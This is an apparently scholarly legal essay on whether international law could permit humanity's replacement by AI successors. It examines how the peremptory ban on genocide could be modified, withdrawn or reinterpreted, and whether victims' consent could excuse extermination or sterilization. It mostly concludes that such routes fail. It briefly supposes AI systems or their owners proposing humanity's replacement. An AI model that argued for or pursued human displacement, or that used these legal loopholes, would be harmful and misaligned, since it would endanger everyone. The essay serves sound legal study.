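No official announces that a peremptory norm has changed, so lawyers would have to infer it from evidence such as government statements, legal opinions, national legislation and UN resolutions. Conclusion 9 gives a subsidiary role to courts, especially the International Court of Justice, and allows expert bodies and leading scholars some weight. According to a UN record of a debate on the conclusions, one delegation objected that the wording on experts and scholars was broader than necessary. The objection concerned identifying peremptory norms, but it applies at least as strongly to removing one, because few governments would accept scholars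 as an authority on whether the ban on genocide had lapsed.

Judges may have more freedom than the formal test suggests. Dire Tladi, who led the Commission's work on peremptory norms and is now a judge of the International Court of Justice, discussed custom in 2021 with the Court's president at the time. In *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law* (2024), he reports her view that a mechanical search for state practice almost always ends with the conclusion that no customary rule exists. Tladi infers that the law is less rigid in practice for those who know how to argue for change. A determined group of governments might therefore need less evidence than the formal test requires, though a court would have good reason to be strict about a permission to exterminate.

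### The circularity problem

Even if nearly every government wanted the change, it is hard to see how a replacement norm could begin. A treaty that contradicted the existing norm would be void, and under conclusion 14 a contrary customary rule "does not come into existence", even if states follow the practice and believe it lawful. The new norm could therefore exist only if it were peremptory from the start. But on the usual account, which Kleinlein calls a two-level process, a rule must become general international law before states can raise it to peremptory rank.

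Changing the prohibition through custom would also be difficult, because custom normally grows by repetition. One state claims a right to fish in certain waters, others copy it or acquiesce, and after some years lawyers recognize a rule. If the practice violates a peremptory norm, every early instance is a breach that other states must refuse to recognize. Killing all of humanity could also happen only once, so it could not start a practice. Supporters of a new rule would have to rely on statements, legislation and preparations, or on the destruction of particular peoples, which would be genocide under the norm still in force.

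The second sentence of the Commission's conclusion 14 preserves the possibility that a later peremptory norm modifies an earlier one. According to the commentary, this requires a practice that states accept as law and that the international community of states "at the same time" recognizes as peremptory. The new norm would therefore become law and become peremptory at once, much as a constitutional amendment does not have to be an ordinary statute first.

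This removes the contradiction but not the practical difficulty, because states would still have to build up a practice that was unlawful until it became law. Some members of the Commission doubted that this could happen. Tladi reports that one, Mahmoud Hmoud, put on record his view that a customary rule could not in practice modify an existing peremptory norm. The Commission itself said that its conclusions do not address modification and that the threshold is very high. Its answer to the circularity problem is therefore a remark in a commentary, and it sets out no procedure.

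A treaty might let states change the prohibition without first violating it. In 1966 the Commission thought a general multilateral treaty was the most likely way to change a peremptory norm. As Kleinlein explains the reasoning, if a large majority of states join a treaty that contradicts the old norm, one must assume that they meant to change the law. The scholar Christos Rozakis concluded that requiring the new norm to be "of the same character" was unrealistic, because the requirement did not match how states make law. In 2022 the Commission considered change through custom more likely, although some scholars, including Orakhelashvili, find it hardly conceivable. A treaty seems more workable than custom for authorizing humanity's replacement, since governments can sign one before anybody has been killed.

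### Telling a change from a failed derogation

A general treaty could change the norm only if it restated the law for everyone and for all later cases. The treaty in the last section authorized one programme and left the prohibition standing for every other purpose, so it was void even though all 193 members were parties.

The ban on derogation is more than a matter of drafting, because a treaty's wording would change what each government gave up. A sceptic could object that any government able to obtain 193 signatures could also find the right words. But a state that signed the modifying treaty would lose the old prohibition's protection for its own people against every other state that met the new conditions, including states it did not trust. It might well refuse to sign, even if it would approve a single programme under agreed supervision.

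Pellet argues that if the Security Council or the General Assembly openly adopted a resolution contradicting a supposedly peremptory rule, this would tend to show that the rule was not peremptory, because the UN is probably the closest thing to the community of states as a whole. A resolution permitting humanity's replacement could therefore be either a failed attempt to derogate from the norm or evidence that the norm no longer existed.

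The argument is more persuasive for the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, than for the Security Council, which has only fifteen members. Even in the Assembly, a resolution can pass with far less support than conclusion 7 requires. Kleinlein proposes a presumption against change, arguing that a society will not often or quickly reverse its most basic norms. A court that applied this presumption would treat an ambiguous resolution as a failed derogation.

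### The precedent of the right to make war

International law once allowed states to use force as an instrument of policy, and today a peremptory norm forbids it. Pellet describes the older right to use force as "probably peremptory". If that is correct, states have already replaced one peremptory norm with an opposite one, so the circularity problem does not make such a change impossible.

This example depends on the right to make war having been peremptory, which is doubtful. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, dozens of states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. If the right had been peremptory, they could not have given it up by treaty and the Pact would have been void. Governments treated it as valid, and the Nuremberg tribunal later relied on it. The old right seems more likely to have been an ordinary freedom. If so, the example shows that states can create a peremptory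 prohibition where there was none, which nobody disputes, but not that they can repeal one.

The Pact also shows how carefully a norm allowing replacement would have to be drafted. If states made replacing human populations a peremptory right, two neighbours that kept promising not to exterminate each other's people might be derogating from that right, and their promise might be void. Hardly any government would accept this. States could more simply restate the old prohibition with an exception, for example by forbidding genocide and extermination except in a programme that ends humanity as a whole and leaves approved successors. The restated prohibition would still be peremptory, and states could still promise each other more protection than it required.

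### Withdrawing recognition or redefining genocide

States might not need a new norm. A norm is peremptory because states recognize it as such, so they could perhaps withdraw their recognition and put nothing in its place. Kleinlein thinks that Article 53 probably does not rule this out, since "modified" can mean changed rather than extinguished. The German scholar Stefan Kadelbach argues that withdrawing recognition without a replacement contradicts the article's clear wording.

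If withdrawal is possible, it avoids the circularity problem, because no contrary rule has to emerge. The prohibition of genocide would become an ordinary rule, which governments could then set aside by a new treaty. The Genocide Convention would still bind its parties, but its terms allow a state to leave at the end of any five-year period by giving six months' notice. The prohibition of crimes against humanity would also have to become an ordinary rule, or it would void that new treaty by itself.

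Withdrawal might also need fewer states than modification. If a norm is peremptory only while a very large and representative majority supports it, a substantial minority could end that status by withdrawing its support. By this reasoning, the 54 African states that could block a new norm in the earlier example could also strip an existing norm of its peremptory status. This is an inference, and most international lawyers would probably resist it. They could cite Kleinlein's presumption against change, which rests on how fundamental the norm is, not on a continuing count of its supporters.

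Governments could also keep the words of the norm but change their meaning. Article 53 restricts formal modification but does not directly restrict reinterpretation. Kleinlein gives the example of the United States, which tried during the "war on terror" to raise the level of suffering that counted as torture and to add a requirement of specific intent. These changes would have allowed it to argue that inflicting pain to save lives was not torture. A government that favoured AI succession could similarly argue that a people is not "destroyed" if minds it created continue its culture.

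Reinterpreting the prohibition seems the most likely of these routes in practice, since a government can announce an interpretation without waiting for others to agree. It is also weak in law, because on the prevailing reading of "destroy" the survival of a people's culture would make no difference. Kleinlein applies the presumption against change to interpretation as well. Kleinlein also raises the possibility that a reading should need stronger support the further it departs from the established one, but admits that it is unclear how this would work. Tladi gives the ban on force as an example of a norm that has withstood such pressure. Some governments and scholars have argued for years that self-defence now covers attacks by armed groups that no state controls, or that states may use force for humanitarian purposes. Tladi doubts that the law has changed in either respect, and thinks the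 ban's peremptory status makes such a change harder.

### Sceptics about peremptory norms

Whether states are entitled to repeal the prohibition of genocide depends on why it binds them, which Article 53 does not explain. In 2001 Italy's delegate at the UN called the article's definition of peremptory norms "tautological", and sceptics have long doubted that anyone can do better. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen complained that writers who believed in such norms could not say precisely which they were. Anthony D'Amato's satirical article *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's Jus Cogens!* (1990) challenged such writers to explain how a peremptory norm arises and how states could ever get rid of one. Ulf Linderfalk has pointed out that lawyers identify peremptory norms by very different, often mutually exclusive criteria.

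In reply to general doubts about the doctrine, Costelloe (2011) writes in *Political Constructivism and Reasoning About Peremptory Norms of International Law* that international lawyers now very widely accept it, though the range of its consequences remains uncertain. The sceptics' criticism is more damaging for disputed norms than for the prohibition of genocide, which is on almost every list of peremptory norms, whatever criterion the list's author uses. But the main theories of peremptory authority still lead to different answers to D'Amato's question about repeal.

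### Theories based on the consent of states

According to consent theories, or voluntarism, international law binds states because they have agreed to it. In the Commission's debates of the 1960s, Antonio de Luna described *jus cogens* as positive law that states create "not as individuals but as organs of the international community". If states created the prohibition of genocide this way, they can undo it the same way. Conclusion 7 fits this theory because it makes a norm's peremptory status depend on what states accept. The theory also fits the Commission's statement, quoted by Tladi, that the values behind peremptory norms "are not static and may evolve over time".

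The main objection is that peremptory norms bind states that never agreed to them. In 2002 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that they apply "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence", which is hard to explain if consent is the source of the obligation. De Luna's phrase suggests the reply that the consent that matters is that of the community of states, and one state cannot veto the community's law, just as one voter cannot veto a statute. This explains why a lone dissenter is bound, but it is inconsistent with the idea that each state is bound only by its own agreement.

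A consent theorist must also accept that genocide would become lawful if almost every government agreed. Many people would think this refutes the theory. Consent theorists usually reply that these critics confuse what the law is with what it ought to be. Pellet similarly says that a rule an activist finds unacceptable can still be binding, and that lawyers observe how law is made without taking part. On this view, humanity's replacement could be lawful even if it were monstrous.

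### Natural law and public order

Natural-law theorists hold that some rules bind states because they are morally necessary, whether or not governments accept them. The Austrian jurist Alfred Verdross argued in 1937 that a treaty is void if it prevents a state from carrying out its essential moral tasks, which include caring for its citizens' welfare. A state that agreed to the death of all its citizens could not perform this task. Parmar and Verma (2025), in *Positivism's Eschewal of Naturalism in Jus Cogens*, defend a modern version in which peremptory norms embody minimum ethical standards, and blame the dominance of positivism for international lawyers' reluctance to see them that way. If they are right, governments could not repeal the ban on genocide by vote, because a vote would not change the ethical standard behind it.

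Costelloe thinks natural law poorly explains why the international legal system accepted peremptory norms, and says any theory must accommodate the world's disagreement about values. If peoples disagree about morality, a claim to know the moral law may be only one culture's opinion. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, believed that even a multicultural world has "an irreducible minimum" that rests on human conscience. Genocide is the best example in support of his view, because governments that agree on little else condemn it.

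However, natural law takes the decision away from governments without guaranteeing humanity's survival. Someone persuaded by Shiller's argument for engineering our extinction might claim that morality requires replacement and that states have no right to forbid it. A natural lawyer would have to show that this is bad moral reasoning, and pointing out that states condemn genocide would not be enough.

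In public-order theories, peremptory norms resemble the public policy rules that stop private parties from making certain contracts. Orakhelashvili (2009), in *Observations on a Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, argues that such norms limit what states may do, so they prevail over contrary practice as well as contrary treaties. Governments therefore could not erode the prohibition of genocide by violating it, however many did so. Orakhelashvili gives more weight to multilateral treaties and UN declarations than to the conduct of individual states as evidence of the whole community's position.

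One objection is that this still leaves repeal possible. If the community's declarations show that a norm is peremptory, later declarations could show that it no longer is. Orakhelashvili also insists that no theory may override Article 53, which expressly provides for modification. His version of the theory therefore makes repeal extremely difficult but not impossible. A stricter version could hold that public order exists to preserve the community, so the community cannot use it to abolish itself. That would protect the prohibition more firmly, but the limit would come from an idea about the purpose of law, not from the text of the Vienna Convention.

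Costelloe offers an alternative that requires no vote or shared morality. He adapts the philosopher John Rawls's method of asking which principles people would choose if a fair procedure represented them all as equals. He does not apply it to the end of humanity, but representatives who did not know whom they stood for would presumably reject a rule that let governments kill their populations, since each might be speaking for someone who wanted to live. Any such method is open to the objection that nobody actually made the choice. Costelloe presents his version as a way to understand why certain norms are fundamental, not as a full account of their legal force.

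### States as trustees

The most direct argument against repeal is in *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, by the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent (2009). A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's interests and must use it on that person's behalf, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. Criddle and Fox-Decent base this duty on Immanuel Kant's account of parents. A child does not consent to being born and cannot survive without support, so the parents owe it care and may not set the terms of the relationship as they please. States likewise hold powers to legislate, judge and enforce that private people may not exercise, and this makes people dependent on them. The law therefore authorizes states to use those powers only for the people subject to them.

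Most human rights protect people's interests, so the theory needs a test for which ones are peremptory. According to Criddle and Fox-Decent, a norm is peremptory if it is indispensable either to everyone's fundamental and equal security or to the rule of law. The prohibitions on genocide and arbitrary killing clearly qualify because these acts "literally annihilate a state's subjects". Respecting peremptory norms is therefore part of what it means to hold sovereign power, so they are not exceptions to sovereignty.

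It seems to follow that states could not repeal the prohibition of genocide even if all of them agreed. If no government has the authority to destroy its own people, 193 governments cannot gain it by acting together, just as trustees cannot give themselves the right to embezzle by voting for it.

Orakhelashvili finds the theory useful but objects that it does not explain why the ban on force between states is peremptory, since that norm protects states from each other. Criddle and Fox-Decent include the ban among the norms that protect people's secure and equal freedom. One could add that invasions kill people. The lawyer John Dehn, in a comment on their essay, doubted that the comparison with a family could extend to outsiders who come under a state's power. Neither objection much helps a defender of replacement, because in the killing case each government would be destroying the people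 for whom it holds power.

The more serious objection concerns Article 53. Criddle and Fox-Decent consider its test of acceptance by states misguided, and Orakhelashvili answers that a theory cannot overrule a treaty provision expressing the will of the international community. A court would almost certainly agree with Orakhelashvili and apply the article as written. A fiduciary theorist could reply that states' power to make treaties comes from the same trust, so no treaty can give them the power to destroy the beneficiaries. No international court has adopted this argument for reading a limit into Article 53.

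Patrick O'Donnell, another commentator on the essay, pointed out that followers of John Locke do not accept that political duties resemble those between parents and children. They hold that adults give governments their authority and can set its terms. Similarly, in English trust law, beneficiaries who are all competent adults and together own everything in a trust can agree to end it, even against the trustee's wishes. If states were trustees in this sense, governments could not authorize humanity's replacement by themselves, but the theory would still have to explain why the people they serve could not release them.

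## Consent of the victims in criminal law and human rights law

The people a replacement would kill or sterilize might consent to it themselves, whatever their governments had signed. Lawyers commonly say that such consent is no defence to an international crime. Schabas (2009), in *Defences to genocide*, dismisses the victim's consent as a defence that can matter elsewhere but is "of little interest" for genocide.

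The statement that a victim's consent is no defence is correct for killing but misleading for sterilization, the transfer of populations and several other crimes, because the definitions of those crimes require force or a lack of consent. A doctor who sterilizes a willing patient has committed no crime and so needs no defence.

A defence matters only once the prosecution has proved every element of a crime. Schabas quotes the legal scholar George Fletcher's division of defences into justifications, which deny that the act was wrong, and excuses, which admit the wrong but deny that the accused is to blame. Consent would have to be a justification, because someone who killed willing victims would argue that the killing wronged nobody.

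### Article 31 of the Rome Statute

The statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda hardly mention defences, according to Wharton, in *Defences to Criminal Liability*. The Rome Statute was the first to codify them for an international criminal court. Article 31 lists four grounds on which an accused person is not responsible:

- a mental disease or defect that destroyed the person's ability to understand or control the conduct
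- intoxication with the same effect, unless the person chose to become intoxicated despite knowing the risk of committing such a crime
- reasonable and proportionate defence against an imminent and unlawful use of force
- duress resulting from a threat of death or serious bodily harm

Other articles deal with mistakes and superior orders, but none mentions the victim's consent. Consent was also absent from the examples of possible defences that a UN committee drew up in 1995, while states were planning the court.

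An official who took part in killing everyone might plead duress, arguing that the regime would have shot anyone who refused. But duress requires that the accused did not intend a greater harm than the one avoided, and killing everyone is a greater harm than the death of one official. Ambos recounts in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility* that a German court refused to weigh life against life after the Second World War, when doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" killings claimed that they had sacrificed a few patients to save many. A judge who followed that court would probably not weigh human lives against the better lives that Shiller expects artificial beings to have.

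However, the list in Article 31 is open. Article 31(3) allows the International Criminal Court to consider other grounds if they come from the law it may apply. Ambos calls this a "window", which the negotiators in Rome thought necessary because they could not foresee every defence. Wharton explains that they seem to have added it mainly because they had dropped a provision on wartime defences, but that its wording is not limited to those. Wharton considers consent as a possible further defence, but only to rape and the recruitment of child soldiers.

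An accused who raised the victim's consent as a defence would need a legal source for it. Article 21 of the Rome Statute allows the International Criminal Court to apply treaties, custom and, failing those, general principles that it derives from national laws. National laws generally do not let people consent to their own killing. In 2006 a Frankfurt court convicted Armin Meiwes of murder, although the man he killed had answered his advertisement for someone willing to be killed. Laws on assisted dying are exceptions, but each allows death only under particular conditions.

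The organizers might instead rely on their own country's law. Article 21 also lets the Court consider, where appropriate, the laws of states that would normally try the case, so the organizers could cite an act of parliament permitting the killing of consenting adults. But Article 21 excludes any principle inconsistent with international law. The organizers would therefore have to show that international law already allowed the killing, which is what they were trying to prove.

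In 1991, while the International Law Commission was drafting a code of international crimes, some of its members suggested that nobody could ever invoke a defence to a crime against humanity. The Commission's rapporteur, Doudou Thiam, disagreed. Wharton recounts that the final draft of 1996 left the courts to decide on defences "in the light of the character of each crime". Under that approach, the character of extermination counts heavily against a defence of consent, because the crime consists of mass killing and its definition contains nothing about what the victims wanted.

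The peremptory status of these crimes does not by itself settle whether the victims' consent is a defence. Bassiouni (2006), in *International Crimes*, lists the consequences of that status: states must prosecute or extradite offenders, no time limit applies, heads of state have no immunity, and superior orders are no defence. The list does not include the victims' consent, so a rule against consent as a defence has to come from the definitions of the crimes or from general criminal law.

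### Crimes defined by force or unwillingness

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), a companion to the Rome Statute, lists the facts a prosecutor must prove for each crime. For the crime against humanity of enforced sterilization, the prosecutor must show that the accused deprived someone of the capacity to reproduce without medical justification and without the person's "genuine consent". A doctor who performs a vasectomy at a man's request therefore has not committed this crime and does not need a defence.

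Notes to the *Elements of Crimes* say that consent to sterilization is not genuine if it was obtained by deception, and that a person may be incapable of genuine consent because of age or a natural or induced incapacity. If a government falsely told people that an operation was reversible, their signed consent would not protect a surgeon who knew the truth. The crime of enforced sterilization does not include birth control that has no permanent effect in practice.

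The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes does not mention genuine consent in its definition of genocide by preventing births. It requires that the accused "imposed" measures on one or more people, but it does not define the word. A doctor who gives a woman contraception at her request does not impose it in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether a government imposes sterilization if it offers public housing only to couples who accept the operation.

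The document's definition of "forcibly", which applies to the transfer of children and of populations, suggests an answer by analogy. Besides physical force, it covers threats, fear of violence, detention, psychological oppression, abuse of power and taking advantage of a coercive environment. Making shelter conditional on sterilization could well be an abuse of power, but opening a free clinic would not be. Two villagers might sign identical forms agreeing to leave their homes, one while free to stay and the other because militiamen were waiting outside. Under the same definition, only the second has been forcibly transferred.

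Lawyers disagree about the role of consent in cases of sexual violence. In Kunarac (2002), the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal defined rape as penetration without the victim's consent, and added that most war crimes and crimes against humanity occur in circumstances so coercive that true consent is impossible. The International Criminal Court's definition instead requires force, threats, coercion or a victim who cannot give genuine consent. Wharton concludes that lack of consent is not an element of rape at that court, so an accused cannot raise consent as a defence. Gonzales (2025) takes the opposite view, describing sex crimes as unique in national and international law because an accused can use consent as a defence.

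Wharton's reading fits the definition's wording better. The practical difference may be small, because evidence that someone freely agreed is also evidence that nobody used force or coercion. If Gonzales is right that the defence applies only to sex crimes, someone accused of killing cannot use it.

The crime of enslavement depends on whether the accused exercised powers of ownership over a person, for instance by buying, selling or lending that person. In Kunarac, the appeals chamber held that the prosecution does not have to prove that the victim did not consent, although consent may be evidence about whether the accused exercised such powers. A worker who can resign is not a slave, but someone who signed a contract to become another person's property would be one if the owner enforced it.

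Whether lack of consent is an element of the crime or consent is a defence also affects how the law treats honest mistakes. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for guilt. Suppose an official forges consent forms and a surgeon, believing them, sterilizes unwilling people. The surgeon may not be guilty of enforced sterilization, because he did not know that they were unwilling. A surgeon who gave lethal injections relying on the same forms could not make this argument about killing, because he knew that the injections would cause death. Both conclusions are inferences from the general rule.

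### Crimes to which consent makes no difference

The drafters expressly ruled out consent as a defence to some crimes. It is a war crime to mutilate people in the power of an adverse party, or to carry out medical or scientific experiments on them, if this kills them or seriously endangers their health. A note in the International Criminal Court's document begins, "Consent is not a defence to this crime." It also forbids any procedure that the person's health does not require and that doctors, following accepted standards, would not perform on free citizens of their own country. Doctors may still give prisoners treatment they need, such as removing an infected appendix. The Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court's *Discussion paper proposed by the Coordinator* (1999) already contained the sentence about consent.

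The history of such experiments explains why the drafters were so strict. After the Second World War, defendants claimed that some subjects of Nazi doctors' experiments had volunteered. The judges answered that nobody living under Nazi rule could truly have agreed to such experiments by the state's doctors, because fear and coercion affected the whole population. The Case Matrix Network, an online resource on international crimes, quotes this ruling and a finding that no subject had been free to withdraw from any experiment.

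This reasoning could apply outside a prison camp. If people already depended on AI systems for their food, medicine and physical safety, and those systems or their owners proposed replacing humanity, a court might doubt that anyone could freely agree. The analogy is imperfect because dependence is not the same as terror, and people who depend on a public health service can still consent to surgery. But an obvious test would be whether people could refuse without losing anything essential.

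The Special Court for Sierra Leone and the International Criminal Court have also rejected consent as a defence to recruiting children under fifteen. The International Criminal Court's trial judges relied on expert testimony that children do not fully understand the forces they are dealing with or the consequences of joining an armed group. That reason concerns children's capacity to consent, so it does not extend to adults.

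The drafters did not mention consent in the case of killing. For genocide by killing, murder and extermination, the prosecutor must prove that the accused killed one or more people, and "killed" means the same as "caused death". A defence lawyer could argue that, because the drafters wrote that consent is no defence to mutilation, they may have meant to leave it available for killing.

The *Elements of Crimes* notes that consent is not a defence to mutilation, but the lack of a similar note for killing is weak evidence that consent is a defence there. The general introduction explains that the lists of elements usually leave defences out, so omitting any mention of consent does not make it a defence. Mutilation needed a special note because surgery ordinarily depends on the patient's consent, and a doctor accused of experimenting on prisoners would naturally have produced consent forms. Killing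 does not ordinarily become lawful when the victim agrees, so the drafters did not have the same reason to add a note.

| Act | What the definition contains | Effect of the victim's free consent |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, as genocide or extermination | No mention of consent or force | Removes no express element; no recognized defence |
| Preventing births, as genocide | "Imposing" measures | Probably no crime |
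| Enforced sterilization | Lack of "genuine consent" | No crime |
| Forcible transfer of a population | Expulsion or other coercion | No crime |
| Rape and other sexual violence | Force, coercion or incapacity to consent | Usually no crime, but coercive circumstances make consent doubtful |
| Enslavement | Powers of ownership | Evidence only |
| Mutilation of, or experiments on, people in enemy hands | A note excluding consent | None |

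The results for preventing births and for killing are inferences from the wording. The others follow more directly from the definitions or, for enslavement, from Kunarac.

### Waiver, alienation and the right to life

Human rights law protects each person's right to life. If that right is what makes killing a person wrong, perhaps the person can waive it. In its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission says that people cannot waive their rights under human rights treaties, but that their free consent "may be relevant to" how those rights apply.

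The International Law Commission's examples, which come from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, make the remark less puzzling. The Covenant forbids forced labour, medical experiments without free consent, compelling an accused person to testify, and marriage without the free consent of both spouses. When a woman takes a job, nobody is forcing her to work, so her right against forced labour is not at stake and she has not waived it. In each example the rule itself gives consent its effect, much as the definition of enforced sterilization does.

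The right to life is not among these examples. The Covenant forbids depriving anyone of life "arbitrarily", so it is debatable whether the ban covers a killing at the victim's own request. The answer depends on what giving up the right would mean.

In a 1978 essay on voluntary euthanasia, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the right to life can be inalienable and still allow a person to choose death. He distinguished waiving a right, which means choosing not to insist on it on one occasion while still holding it, from permanently transferring or abandoning it, which the holder of an inalienable right cannot do. A landowner who lets a neighbour cross a field waives the right to exclude him and can refuse him tomorrow, but selling the field would alienate that right. On Feinberg's account, the right to life leaves its holder to decide whether to go on living, just as freedom of movement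 includes the freedom to stay at home.

In Feinberg's terms, a person who agrees to die can waive the right to life without alienating it, even though she cannot reclaim it afterwards. A patient who has asked for a lethal injection keeps the right until the injection takes effect, and can still send the doctor away. If she had alienated the right, the doctor could go ahead over her protests.

The difference between waiving and alienating the right to life matters for any programme that needs planning. Suppose everyone signs an agreement in 2030 to die in 2040. If the organizers may kill a woman who changes her mind in 2039, the agreement purports to alienate her right to life, and Feinberg's argument does not support it. If she can withdraw at any moment, the agreement is at most a standing waiver. Eight billion people would then have to remain willing for ten years, and any of them could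 prevent their own killing by objecting.

Some people deny that a person may waive the right to life. Kant thought that people who kill themselves treat their own humanity merely as a means, and many religions teach that our lives are not ours to end. The law is inconsistent on this question. Many countries no longer punish attempted suicide, but most still punish helping someone else commit suicide.

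### What the law on assisted dying allows

Human rights courts have considered consent to death mainly in cases about illness. Diane Pretty, a British woman with motor neurone disease, wanted an assurance that prosecutors would not charge her husband if he helped her to die. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life does not include a right to die, either at another person's hands or with the state's help. The judges accepted that the ban on assistance might interfere with her private life but found it justified as a protection for vulnerable people.

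The Court reached a similar result in *Karsai v. Hungary* (2024). Dániel Karsai, a human rights lawyer with the same kind of disease, complained that Hungary would punish anyone who helped him die, even abroad. The judges noted a growing trend in Europe towards allowing assisted dying, but most states there still forbade it. The Court left Hungary wide discretion and found, by six votes to one, that it had not violated Karsai's rights.

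*Pretty* and *Karsai* show that states may forbid a person to accept help in dying, but not that they must. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), a doctor had given a lethal injection to a woman with long-standing depression, at her request. The Court held that the right to life does not by itself prohibit euthanasia if the law provides adequate safeguards. It faulted Belgium only for how the authorities reviewed and investigated the death. *Mortier* is the best European authority for the view that consent can help make a killing lawful.

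The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the Covenant, takes much the same position in its General Comment 36 of 2018. It does not require states to ban assisted dying, but states that let doctors help adults who are in severe pain and wish to die with dignity, such as the terminally ill, must have robust safeguards. These must verify that each patient's decision is free, informed, explicit and unambiguous, and protect patients from pressure and abuse. The Committee's comments are influential interpretations but do not bind states by themselves.

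Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went furthest towards individual choice. In February 2020 it struck down a ban on organized assistance with suicide and held that every person has a right to a self-determined death, regardless of illness. The state may not judge a person's reasons by general ideas of what makes life worth living. A healthy German could therefore decide to die because she thought machines deserved the planet more than she did. But the judgment concerns suicide, and killing another person at their request is still a crime in Germany. The court also held that the state may protect people from pressure and that nobody has to assist.

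A state can override a person's consent even in much less serious matters. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto a mattress. French authorities banned the practice, and France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995 on grounds of human dignity. Wackenheim argued that dignity consisted in having a job. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Human Rights Committee rejected his claim that the ban was discriminatory and accepted that France could treat the ban as necessary to protect public order, including human dignity.

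The Committee allowed France to override a willing adult's choice but did not hold that every state must do so. Someone who opposed replacement could cite the case to defend a law against consensual killing, but not to prove that international law forbids consensual killing where no such law exists.

By 2026 laws on assisted dying differed widely. In the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada and Spain a doctor may give the lethal drug, while in Switzerland and Oregon the person must take it themselves. Uruguay's parliament voted to legalize euthanasia in October 2025, and a month later Slovenian voters rejected an assisted dying law in a referendum. Most countries still forbid both practices.

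Assisted-dying laws would not cover a programme to kill everyone. They apply to an individual who asks to die, and most also require a serious illness or suffering. The state must check that the person is not under pressure, but a government that campaigned for universal death would itself be applying pressure. A defender of replacement can fairly say that these laws show there is no absolute rule against killing a willing person, but the laws provide no precedent for killing healthy people to serve a public purpose.

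### Sterilization that everyone accepted

Compulsory sterilization is a crime because the victims do not consent. If the authorities sterilized the whole population without consent, prosecutors could charge enforced sterilization as a crime against humanity without showing that anyone meant to destroy a group. If every adult freely asked for the operation, it would not meet the definition, even if the same number of people were sterilized. Humanity would die out in both cases, unless in the voluntary case the children chose not to be sterilized when they grew up.

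Much would therefore depend on whether consent was genuine, and the history of sterilization gives reason for suspicion. During India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977, officials sterilized millions of people, many after threats to their jobs, wages or housing. In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011), a Roma woman had signed a request for sterilization while in labour, after hospital staff told her that another pregnancy could kill her or the baby. The European Court of Human Rights held that she had not given informed consent and that the operation was inhuman and degrading treatment.

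Deception could be harder to judge. Suppose that a government accurately described the operation but lied about its reasons, telling people that the AI systems replacing them were conscious when its own scientists thought they were not. Under many national laws, a lie about what an act is cancels consent, but a lie about the reasons for agreeing to it does not. The note in the *Elements of Crimes* does not make this distinction. It excludes consent "obtained through deception", which could include consent that people would have refused without the lie about their successors.

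The definition requires the consent of "the person or persons concerned", so the consent of a majority, however large, would not defeat a charge of sterilizing the minority by force. If 99 percent of the world's population wanted sterilization and the authorities forced it on the remaining 1 percent, the victims would number about 80 million.

Consent also complicates the charge of genocide. A government that openly intended to end a people through sterilization that each member had truly requested would have genocidal intent, but it would not have "imposed" the measures, so the act itself would be missing. Saying that a policy is imposed on a group even when every member accepts it would depart from the word's ordinary meaning, and courts are supposed to interpret crimes strictly.

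### If every victim agreed to die

Suppose a nation consists of a million healthy adults. All of them agree, with full information and under no pressure, that the state should kill them so that AI systems can use their territory. Each can withdraw consent until the last moment, but nobody does. A state agency then kills them all. No real population could meet these conditions, but they isolate the question of consent.

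On a plain reading, this is genocide. The agency has caused the deaths of members of a national group, in a pattern of similar conduct, with intent to destroy the group. The definition requires that measures to prevent births be "imposed" and that children be "forcibly" transferred, but it has no such word for killing. This contrast is some evidence that the victims' wishes are irrelevant to killing, though the drafters probably never imagined willing victims.

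A stronger argument is that a group's members have no right to consent to its destruction. The Genocide Convention protects groups "as such", and a people includes more than its living members. Each member can leave the group or decline to have children, and the group may disappear as a result, but this does not mean that the members can authorize someone else to destroy it. Although the victims could give up their own claims, they could not release their killers from the duty not to commit genocide, which every state owes to all the others.

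This argument explains why other states could still object, but it is less clear about what they would be objecting to. If every member of a group wants it to end, it is hard to say whose interests the killing harms, other than those of people not yet born. One answer, from the General Assembly's 1946 resolution, is that genocide deprives humanity of the contributions that human groups make. Surviving peoples suffer that loss when one people dies, but if all of humanity died, no human community would be left to suffer it.

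The opposing argument is that a crime against people requires unwilling victims. It draws on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no wrong. The same resolution of 1946 called genocide a denial of a group's right to exist, and on this view, doing what the group has asked does not deny it that right. The lack of consent also helps to explain why mass killing is so terrible, since victims such as the Rohingya had no choice about what Myanmar's soldiers did to them.

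The argument is more persuasive for extermination than for genocide, because extermination requires an "attack directed against" a civilian population. Doctors in the Netherlands ended the lives of nearly 10,000 people under the euthanasia law in 2024. The patients were civilians, the doctors killed them deliberately, and the state had set up the system. Hardly any lawyer would call this a crime against humanity, and the obvious reason is that nobody attacked the patients. If so, consent can prevent even a deliberate killing from meeting the definition, although the definition does not mention consent. The *Elements of Crimes* also require judges to interpret crimes against humanity strictly, which would favour the accused if "attack" were ambiguous.

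Prosecutors could answer that the Dutch cases differ in more than consent. The Dutch state does not seek any particular patient's death, and the patient starts the process. An attack requires a policy that a state or organization actively promotes or encourages. In the imagined nation, the state wants everyone dead and obtains their agreement in order to kill them. On this view, the killing is an attack because of the state's purpose, and the victims' consent only helps the state carry it out.

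The disagreement is over whether a state can "attack" people who sincerely welcome what it does to them. In ordinary language the word suggests hostility, but the legal definition requires only a course of conduct involving the listed acts and a policy behind it. Mass killing under a state plan fits the wording of that definition. A court would probably convict, partly for fear that an acquittal would encourage governments to manufacture consent. This is a prediction, since no court has heard a case with willing victims on this scale.

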